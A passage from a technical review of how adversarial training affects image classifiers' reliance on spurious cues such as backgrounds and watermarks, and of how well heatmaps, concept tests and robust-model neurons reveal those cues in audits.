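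Spreading the weight also helps against an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The largest error is then the budget times the largest single weight, so weights of (0.5, 0.5) halve it. An L-infinity attack limits the change to each input separately, so the attacker can change the second input without changing the first any less. The largest error is then the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both sets of weights, so using the spurious feature does not reduce the error.

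This changes if the two features differ in scale. Suppose the spurious feature equals $s$ times $y$. For each attack, the table shows the spurious feature's share of the prediction under the best weights, calculated from the same three rules.

| Attack | $s=1/3$ | $s=1$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| L2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| L-infinity | 0% | Any share | 100% |

If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it is enough to predict $y$, and changing the feature by 0.2 then moves the prediction by only 0.067. The model relies entirely on the larger feature under an L-infinity attack, but always uses both features under the other two attacks.

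Adversarial training makes a model keep the features that are large compared with the attack, whether or not they belong to the object. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier dropped thousands of weak inputs and kept a dependable one, because the weak inputs had tiny means and the attacker could shift all of them at once. The water around an otter is also large compared with the attack, so a model can keep relying on it.

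### The theorem and its assumptions

In practice, a spurious feature usually predicts the label less well than a core feature does. The theorem of Moayeri and colleagues covers this case for linear regression with squared error. It assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and that the output depends only on the core features plus independent Gaussian noise. For an attack of size $\varepsilon$ in the norm $p$, the average worst-case loss of the weights $\theta$ is then

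$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. The norm $q$ is the largest weight for L1 attacks, the Euclidean length of the weights for L2 attacks and the sum of absolute weights for L-infinity attacks.

The proof starts from the fact that the worst attack adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the absolute error on each example. Before the attack, the error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, so its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$. Squaring the sum and averaging gives $\sigma_\theta^2+2c_1\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$, which rearranges into the formula.

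Training thus has to balance ordinary error against the size of the weights. Suppose a core and a spurious feature each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the output equals the core feature plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The formula gives these losses.

| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
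| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.018 | 0.276 | 0.375 |

Moving a fifth of the weight to the spurious feature nearly doubles the ordinary error but lowers the loss under an L2 attack. The same change raises the loss under an L-infinity attack of equal size.

The theorem only rewrites the loss, and the more specific claims about each norm come from minimising that loss numerically in an example with two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. Under L-infinity attacks, the model used the spurious features only when the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers then disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, performance consistently fell more for a model that used all five features than for one restricted to the core features.

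Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their theorem. The core and spurious features must be separate inputs, which excludes cues such as an overall colour cast, and the result describes the average loss over the whole distribution rather than training on a finite sample. The theorem also does not account for deep networks learning their own features. It gives a reason to expect more reliance on backgrounds, but experiments are needed to establish whether this happens in real networks.

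### Changing the background

Moayeri and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 and ten ResNet-50 models adversarially trained on ImageNet. Five models of each architecture were trained with L2 radii from 0.25 to 5, and five with L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Two of their benchmarks paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and takes the new background from either another photograph of the same class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between these two cases is the background gap. In Waterbirds, the gap is the difference in accuracy between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one. The table shows how many robust models had a larger gap than the standard model with the same architecture.

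| Benchmark | L2 models | L-infinity models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Five or six out of ten is about what we would expect if L-infinity training had no consistent effect. The results for L2 training are much clearer. The ten models are related, so they aren't ten independent tests, but the gaps also grew almost steadily with the attack budget, which is hard to explain by chance.

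Low accuracy complicates the comparison, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. L2 training with radius 5 lowers the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 56.1%. When random backgrounds replace same-class ones, this model loses 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard model. On Wide ResNet-50, training with radius 5 made even the absolute gap between accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds 50% larger. Some L-infinity versions of that network seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the standard version, which the theory does not explain.

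For Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new linear layer. Wang and colleagues recommend the same setup for auditing a new dataset without new adversarial training. The linear layer examined in such an audit probably relies on backgrounds more than the final layer of an ordinary network would.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared the models on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed at home against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. Robust models kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard models did. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to whole photographs, the fraction was roughly the same for all models. They conclude that robust models do worse specifically when spurious correlations no longer hold.

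This evidence is weaker, because an unusual angle also changes how the object looks. A model may also keep a smaller fraction of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet simply because it is less accurate to begin with. If every model lost 40 percentage points on ObjectNet, one with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would keep 47% of it, and one with 60% would keep only 33%, even if both relied equally on backgrounds. It would be better to compare the robust models with standard models that have the same ImageNet accuracy.

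### A planted colour cue

Moayeri and colleagues also asked whether a spurious cue can protect a classifier against attacks. They shifted the colour of every CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.25 to one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule was to make images from the first five classes redder and images from the other five greener. In the strongest version of the dataset, 95% of the images followed this rule. In the weakest, half did, so the colour carried no information about the class. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on each version and attacked it on test images with the same colour rule.

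A stronger colour cue raised accuracy on unaltered images, as expected, because the colour narrows ten classes to five. It raised accuracy under attack even more, and the difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest cues was up to four times as large there as on unaltered images. A second experiment, which used brightness instead of colour as the cue, had a similar result.

The size of the cue makes this plausible. To turn a red-shifted image into a green-shifted one, an attacker has to change two colour values in each of 1,024 pixels by 0.25, a change of length

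$$\sqrt{2\times1024}\times0.25\approx11.3$$

That is more than twice the largest L2 radius used to train the 20 ImageNet models, whose images have 49 times as many pixels. An attacker can still mislead the classifier in other ways, but can't easily erase the evidence that the colour provides.

In a more natural version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the ImageNet models on ImageNet-9, once with same-class backgrounds and once with random ones. In nearly all cases, the same-class backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised ordinary accuracy.

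These results are evidence that spurious correlations are not the general cause of adversarial vulnerability. They also show what adversarial training could gain from a conspicuous cue. But the colour experiment used standard models and kept the cue at test time, so it does not measure whether adversarial training increases reliance on the cue. Reversing the colour rule at test time would presumably have lowered accuracy.

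### Relative foreground sensitivity

The tests with new backgrounds use composite pictures. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) instead adds noise to either the object or the background of ordinary photographs. Its dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Crowd workers outlined the objects, so the outlines do not depend on any network's heatmaps, unlike the masks in Salient ImageNet.

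Some models tolerate noise better than others, so the raw losses are hard to compare. Let $a_{bg}$ be a model's accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ its accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 90% with background noise and 70% with object noise. Its average is 80%, so the largest possible gap is 40 points and its score is 0.5. A model with accuracies of 60% and 40% also has a gap of 20 points, but its largest possible gap is 100 points, so its score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that the model depends on the object as much as its average allows, and a negative score means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise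 does.

The researchers fitted a linear head for the ten classes to each network and repeated the test at seven noise levels, with ten draws of noise per image. L2 adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of all groups, "much lower than standard ResNets". They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. All networks had at least 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain these results.

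On average, the heatmaps of all types of model overlapped with the objects to a similar extent, even though the models reacted very differently to noise. An auditor who checked only whether a robust model's heatmaps lay on the object would have missed its greater sensitivity to the background.

The effect of the training radius is less clear. In the RIVAL10 study it made little difference to the score, but on the same dataset *Explicit Tradeoffs* found that the score fell as the L2 radius grew.

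### The 42-model comparison

Singla and colleagues applied the same formula to the 1,000 classes of Salient ImageNet, using the enlarged core masks instead of object outlines, and called the result relative core sensitivity. It averaged 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for robust ones. The drop comes entirely from the robust models with radius 3.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Points lost, noise outside the core | Points lost, noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
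|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4 | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.417 |
| ResNet-18, radius 1 | 86.4 | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.424 |
| ResNet-18, radius 3 | 80.8 | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.313 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.464 |
| ResNet-50, radius 1 | 91.7 | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.479 |
| ResNet-50, radius 3 | 82.0 | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.309 |

The ResNet-50 with radius 3 scores lower than the standard one, but noise outside the core lowers its accuracy by fewer points. As a fraction of the loss from noise on the core, this loss is also slightly smaller than the standard model's. Its score is lower largely because it is less accurate even without noise. The formula compares the gap with the largest possible gap, which a model can reach only if its accuracy is close to 100% when the core is intact. A model with 82.0% accuracy that ignored everything outside the core, and lost as much as this one from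 noise on the core, would score 0.42, still below the standard ResNet-50.

For ResNet-18, the adversarially trained models do lose more points than the standard one when noise is added outside the core. Overall, the 42-model comparison is weak evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. The RIVAL10 study uses the same formula but is more convincing, because its models were all accurate on unaltered photographs.

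### The 89-model study

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and colleagues compared 89 models. Their results section and two appendices report that adversarially trained models are the most biased towards spurious features and CLIP models the least. The introduction states the reverse, which makes the paper appear to contradict the findings above.

The results section uses the two accuracies behind the spurious gap, $\mathrm{acc}(T)$ on the images with the strongest cues and $\mathrm{acc}(B)$ on those with the weakest. Models with a higher value of one usually have a higher value of the other, so Wang and colleagues fit a line $\beta$ that predicts the second from the first. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the line:

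$$\mathrm{acc}(B)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}(T)\big)$$

If the line predicts 65% for models with 85% accuracy on the cue-rich images, one that reaches only 60% has an effective robustness of −5 points. Unlike the spurious gap alone, this measure takes accuracy into account. CLIP models without training on ImageNet labels did much better than the line predicts, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of all groups. The sentence in the introduction is almost certainly a slip, because it cites in support *Explicit Tradeoffs*, which found that robust models rely more on spurious cues.

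The corrected result agrees with the RIVAL10 study, but the images were ranked using a robust ResNet-50. Images rank at the bottom when that network's spurious neurons respond weakly to them. These neurons were chosen because they add to the class score, so a weak response directly lowers the network's score. Similar robust networks probably have similar neurons, so part of their poor result may come from how the test was built, as with their low AUC on Spurious ImageNet. ImageNet-9, Waterbirds and RIVAL10 don't have this problem.

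### Where the measures disagree

The four studies mostly agree that L2 adversarial training with a large radius increases reliance on spurious cues. However, they are not fully independent, because Moayeri and Feizi co-wrote all four and at least three used robust networks from the same published collection.

The real disagreement is over CLIP. It has the best effective robustness in the 89-model study, but two CLIP transformers have the lowest relative core sensitivity of the 42 models, at 0.14 and 0.12. Singla and colleagues suspect that the text descriptions CLIP uses to name classes make it more vulnerable to spurious cues. But CLIP may just be better at recognising noisy objects. The better of the two transformers loses about as much as a standard ResNet-50 from noise outside the core (7.3 points), but only about half as much from noise on the core (17.7 points).

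The two measures also differ in scope, because noise outside the core damages any context a model uses, whereas the rankings concern specific cues that correlate with ImageNet's labels. A model that never learned from those labels may use context in general but rely little on these cues. Effective robustness dropped considerably when Wang and colleagues' comparison included CLIP models with a linear head fitted to ImageNet, which supports this explanation.

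Wang and colleagues, some of whom had used noise themselves, now object that the results depend on the strength of the noise and that only some models are trained with noise. Their measure avoids these problems but depends on which cues the robust network uses.

Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looks beyond adversarial training to compare supervised and self-supervised networks. Kang removes one image patch at a time from a network's input and measures how much the network relies on patches outside the object. The training method substantially affected this reliance even when the architecture was the same, so an auditor may not be able to substitute one model for another just because both were trained on ImageNet. The models do share some cues, however, since Kang also found classes in which several models relied strongly on such patches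 for many images.

### Using one robust model as the source of cues

Wang and colleagues argue that greater reliance on spurious features makes a robust model more suitable for an audit, because an audit that uses a model favouring these features should miss fewer of them. They think the main patterns that other models use but a robust model ignores are adversarial ones that mean nothing to people, so an audit can leave them out.

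The first part of the argument is reasonable for large, conspicuous cues such as water or sky, although it comes with more false alarms, such as water for the merganser. The second part is too optimistic, because a robust model may also ignore faint marks that are meaningful to people, such as small calcifications in X-rays.

Wang and colleagues also point out that their robust ResNet-50 and five very different models tend to have large spurious gaps for the same classes. This supports using the robust model to choose which classes to check for problems, but not to estimate how much the audited model depends on a given cue.

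Using a robust model trained with a smaller radius could reduce false alarms. In the 42-model comparison, the ResNets with radius 1 had about the same relative core sensitivity as the standard ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs* reports an ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 70.4% for the ResNet-50 with radius 1, compared with 62.8% for radius 3. A smaller radius may also make the neurons harder to read, so an auditor would first have to check whether people can still name the cues.

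## Tests of explanations with planted spurious cues

When an audit reports that a classifier recognises drakes by the water around them, an engineer can check this by adding noise to the water or collecting new photographs. Finding what the audit missed is harder. Nobody has a full list of the cues that an ImageNet classifier uses, so the share that a method finds is unknown. Without such a list, false alarms are also hard to count, because a cue that has no effect in one test may matter in another.

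Researchers can plant a spurious cue so that they know in advance what an explanation should show. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model and confirm that it relies on the mark. An explanation should reveal the mark in this model but not in a model that doesn't use it. Plumb and colleagues similarly built classifiers with known blindspots. Most planted-cue tests examine post hoc explanations, such as heatmaps, which researchers compute from a trained model.

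### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three datasets: hand X-rays in five age categories, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, which was "pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays.

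A model trained on such images doesn't necessarily use the cue, so the researchers checked. They took images without the cue that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction changed to the class with the planted cue. If $h(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the cue, and $c$ is that class, the spurious score is

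$$\Pr\big[h(x^{+})=c \;\big|\; h(x)\neq c\big]$$

A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. A model with a score of 0.9 would relabel 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children as "pre-puberty" once the tag was added.

The researchers then applied three kinds of explanation.

- Feature attribution produces a map of the pixels that matter for a prediction. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network).
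- Concept activation starts from images that a user has collected to show a concept, such as a hospital tag. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations from those of other images, which gives a direction for the concept. The method they tested, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction.
- Training-point ranking uses influence functions to estimate which training images had the most effect on the model's loss for a given test image.

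### Misses and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity of attribution maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The ideal map for a model that relies on the cue highlights only the cue. The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
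|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relying on the tag, image with tag; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Model relying on blur, image with blur; ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Model relying on the tag and clean model, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clean model, image with tag; ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag and looks at an image that has one will see it highlighted in the maps. The maps hardly help with blur, even when the engineer knows about the blur.

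The third row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. High similarity would mean that the faulty model's maps look normal, and this was clearly the case for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, but they still concluded that these maps don't reveal the fault. The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the similarity between two clean models trained from different random starting points. If that is also about 0.37, an engineer can learn nothing from the difference, but if it is 0.8, the faulty model's maps do look unusual. An engineer would also normally have no clean model to compare with the faulty one.

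The last row covers false alarms, where clean models' maps also highlighted the tag, though somewhat less. For the dog breeds, the gradient maps of clean models were closer to the ideal map than the maps of models that relied on the tag (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. These figures are average similarities, so they don't show what share of clean models an engineer would wrongly reject.

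Concept activation (TCAV) detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test showed no difference between faulty and clean models. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps, but someone has to think of the cue first. The researchers also examined ACE, which generates its own concepts by dividing images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

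Concept directions can mislead in the same way as the named concepts in a bottleneck model. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the linear classifiers that define these directions are often accurate while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

Training-point ranking worked only if the engineer chose a test image with the cue and noticed that the top-ranked training images had it too. A common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, rose for faulty models, so an engineer who relied on it would trust those models more.

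### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
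|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the user doesn't know the cue.

The ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, one point lower than the clean model, while those without explanations rated both the same. These explanations may therefore have raised some suspicion, but a median of 3 would not stop a deployment. With influence functions, the median was 3 in every condition, so they didn't help participants distinguish the models.

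The results apply to the tested explanations on standard models. In Barlow and Salient ImageNet, the candidate cues come from the neurons. The study didn't include this kind of audit, so we don't yet know whether people would recognise a hospital tag from such a neuron.

### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain information about a cue even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity of almost zero for two images of random noise, so the measure probably depends heavily on the images and their scaling. It also can't compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation,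 which need their own similarity measures.

Their alternative replaces the user with a second classifier that takes an explanation as input and predicts whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue.

1. For each planted cue, they train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't, all from different random starting points.
2. They generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and train the second classifier to tell the two groups apart.
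3. They test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5.

The score comes from information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations from models with the cue and $Q$ the distribution from models without it. With equal numbers of each, the lowest possible average loss of the second classifier, in bits, is

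$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The trained classifiers were often too far from optimal for the loss to be a reliable estimate, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

The tests used dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. The planted cue was a square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image. The tests covered three explanation methods: Integrated Gradients, a method that ranks training images, and a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations. The table gives overall scores.

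| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores are above 0.5. The most surprising results come from images without the cue that belong to a class unrelated to it. On 3dshapes, heatmaps of these images still revealed the faulty models with at least 98.4% accuracy, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would alert a person. They suggest that learning a spurious cue can change how a model processes unrelated classes.

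But the second classifier was trained on 70 models with the exact fault it was meant to detect. An engineer who has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it can't train such a classifier. A stricter test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on a square and test it on models that rely on a stripe. The images are also much simpler than photographs.

The two studies are compatible. Together they are evidence that people miss an unfamiliar cue when they look at standard explanations, even though the explanations contain traces of it. These traces, which the divergence scores pick up, may be useful for an automatic detector but don't help an engineer who has to name the cue and repair the model.

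### Gradients of standard and robust models

Adebayo and colleagues tested only models without adversarial training, and suspected that this might explain some of their results. They cited *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), which uses a test called DiffROAR to check whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful for the task. DiffROAR removes pixels and retrains the model.

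1. They train a standard or robust model and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. They make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the highest-ranked $k$ per cent of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the lowest-ranked $k$ per cent. The other pixels are set to zero.
3. They train a new model on each copy and compare the accuracies on test images with the same treatment:

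$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{top }k}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

If the new models reach 60% with the top-ranked pixels and 65% with the bottom-ranked ones, the score is −5 points. The ranking is then worse than a random order, which has an expected score of 0. Retraining is necessary because images with missing pixels, like the black patches that Salient ImageNet avoids, would differ from the images the original model was trained on.

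On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, standard ResNets had negative scores when the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels. The pixels with the largest gradients were therefore less useful than those with the smallest. Robust ResNets had positive scores, and a larger attack radius in training raised them further. Robust versions of three other network designs also scored higher than standard ones. With 20% of the pixels kept, the standard versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while the robust versions scored about 15.

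The contrast was less extreme in simpler networks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, even standard networks had positive scores, but robust networks scored 10 to 30 points higher with 10% of the pixels kept.

The test assumes that the retrained models learn the same features as the original. Nobody knows whether this is true for real photographs, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was.

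### A digit and an empty patch

Each image in this dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other contains a square patch with a few lines, which is the same for all classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and robust models both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so they were not using it.

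The standard models' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust models' gradients highlighted only the digit. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and two other attribution methods showed the same contrast.

Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage. For an image with the digit at the top, a standard model's gradient also highlights the bottom, because the digit appears there in other images. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. On this version, the gradients of standard models highlighted only the digit.

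They also proved a version of this for an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. The input has $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random for each image. The theorem concerns a classifier with the largest possible margin, which is the kind of solution that training approaches in this setting if it converges. One such classifier has a gradient of equal size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, its gradient map would mark five equally, although only one contains the signal. In an experiment with ten blocks, a standard network behaved this way, while a robust network singled out the right block.

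This result is directly relevant to false alarms because the empty patch, like the hospital tag in a clean model, is visible but unused, and the maps of robust models left it out. It is the best evidence in this section for a benefit of adversarial training, but it concerns attribution maps rather than complete audits, and several questions remain open.

In BlockMNIST, the only useful information is the digit, which is a core feature. A planted-cue test would add a second source of information, such as a tag that usually accompanies one digit, and check whether the maps show how much the model relies on each. DiffROAR can't test this either, because it gives credit for any pixels that help predict the label, so a robust model that highlighted the water around every otter could score well.

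A robust model's maps, like robust features, don't show what a separate standard model relies on. The study also didn't ask people to identify anything from the maps, and it didn't test the neural features that Barlow and Salient ImageNet use.

Robust models tend to have more stable maps, but *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. Shah and colleagues note that a map that is the same for every image would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

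### Watermarks that the model ignores

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) examined false alarms with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They trained models on three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and in the third version none did.

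The confounded models did use the watermark. Their AUC for distinguishing dogs from cats was 0.92 on test images with the same correlation but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced models scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers then computed five kinds of attribution map for each test image, with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked region by the average for the whole image, so a value of 1 means the region has average importance. If the maps reflected what the models had learned about the label, this ratio should have been much higher for the confounded models.

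The ratio was high in all three settings whenever the watermark was visible. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while the correlation between watermark and class explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, produced similar maps. In a further test, the maps gave the watermark much less importance when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels.

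A balanced model may have a legitimate use for the watermark. If the watermark overlaps an ear, the model may need to recognise it in order to discount it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, because it carries no information about the label by itself but helps to remove noise from another input. Suppression can't explain the high ratio in models that never saw a watermark in training, however. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a correction for suppressors, PatternLocal, which reduced false positives on a benchmark with known answers.

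Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience is the main cause. The BlockMNIST results suggest that it isn't the only one. When the digit is always at the top, the lines in the empty patch are just as conspicuous, but the standard models' gradients don't highlight them. The watermark differs from that patch because it lies over a region that may contain part of the animal. The researchers also used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it, so signed maps might separate the models better. Repeating the experiment with robust models would show whether adversarial training reduces this kind of false alarm too.

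The result casts doubt on a famous success of attribution maps. In 2019, a map indicated that a classifier used a photographer's watermark to recognise horses, and researchers took this as proof that the method could detect reliance on a cue. The model may well have relied on the watermark, but a model that didn't could have produced a similar map.

### Cues that move, spread or have no name

The position of a cue can affect whether an audit finds it. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) placed watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs. SpRAy, a common method, groups similar heatmaps to find unusual ones. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, SpRAy works only for well-localised cues that appear in similar places, and a person still has to judge what each group means. Hinns and Martens instead divide each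 image into named segments and average the attribution within each. In one example, the average was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

This method can find a cue wherever it appears, but only if the segmentation model recognises the cue. Clark and colleagues' objection also applies to the high value for the watermark, so an auditor needs to compare it with the value from a model without the fault. Hinns and Martens made such a comparison on BAR, the dataset of actions in typical places. Adding less typical photographs to the training set made the person more important in all three actions they examined and generally made segments such as rock and water less important.

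*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies how common the cue is. It trains 17 models on three CIFAR-10 classes, adding a coloured square to a different share of the dog images for each model, from 0% to 100%. It then adds the square to images of ships and measures how accurately each model still classifies them. Researchers can therefore compare an explanation with how much a model relies on the square, rather than only whether it does.

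A method that finds directions without labels comes closer to the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what the spurious cue is. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a network that relied on a planted watermark. The method learned six directions in the last convolutional layer, and one of them detected the watermark. The overlap between the regions it marked and the true watermark regions was 85% of their combined area. The researchers already knew about the watermark when they looked for it among the six directions, so this doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know about it would have recognised it.

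*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods that use explanations to guide training. Its images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and the planted cue is a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. No map can locate the colour cast, so it would also be a good test for neuron labelling, which Singla and Feizi expected to struggle with cues that have no location. Moayeri and colleagues also planted a colour shift, but used it to study accuracy under attack.

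### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a full audit based on robust features with the same audit based on standard features. Shah and colleagues compare robust and standard models but test only attribution maps. The evaluation of spuriosity rankings on UrbanCars and CelebA uses known cues but does not repeat the test with standard features.

Such a comparison would need a set of standard classifiers, some with a planted cue and some without. One group of auditors would inspect neurons from a robust network and another would inspect neurons from a standard network. Both groups would have the same photographs, heatmaps and time limit, and would write down the cues they suspect without knowing which classifiers are faulty. The cues should include a conspicuous tag, a blurred background, a colour cast and a faint mark. Robust features should be more useful for finding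 the tag, and standard features for finding a mark so faint that an adversary could erase it during training.

If both groups use a fixed outside network, the pictures of its neurons will be the same for faulty and clean classifiers. A neuron that responds to the tag would look equally suspicious in both cases, so the trial would need a follow-up test on each audited classifier, such as adding the tag to other images. The trial would also need many clean classifiers, because even with no false alarms among 20 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

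## Auditing standard models without a robust feature layer

Newer tools examine a standard model directly instead of describing it with a robust model's features. Some break its activations into simpler features. Others delete parts of a photograph, generate edited photographs or list candidate cues in words. Whether robust features are still needed depends partly on how much easier they are to interpret, which the Barlow and Salient ImageNet studies did not measure.

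### How much more readable is a robust network?

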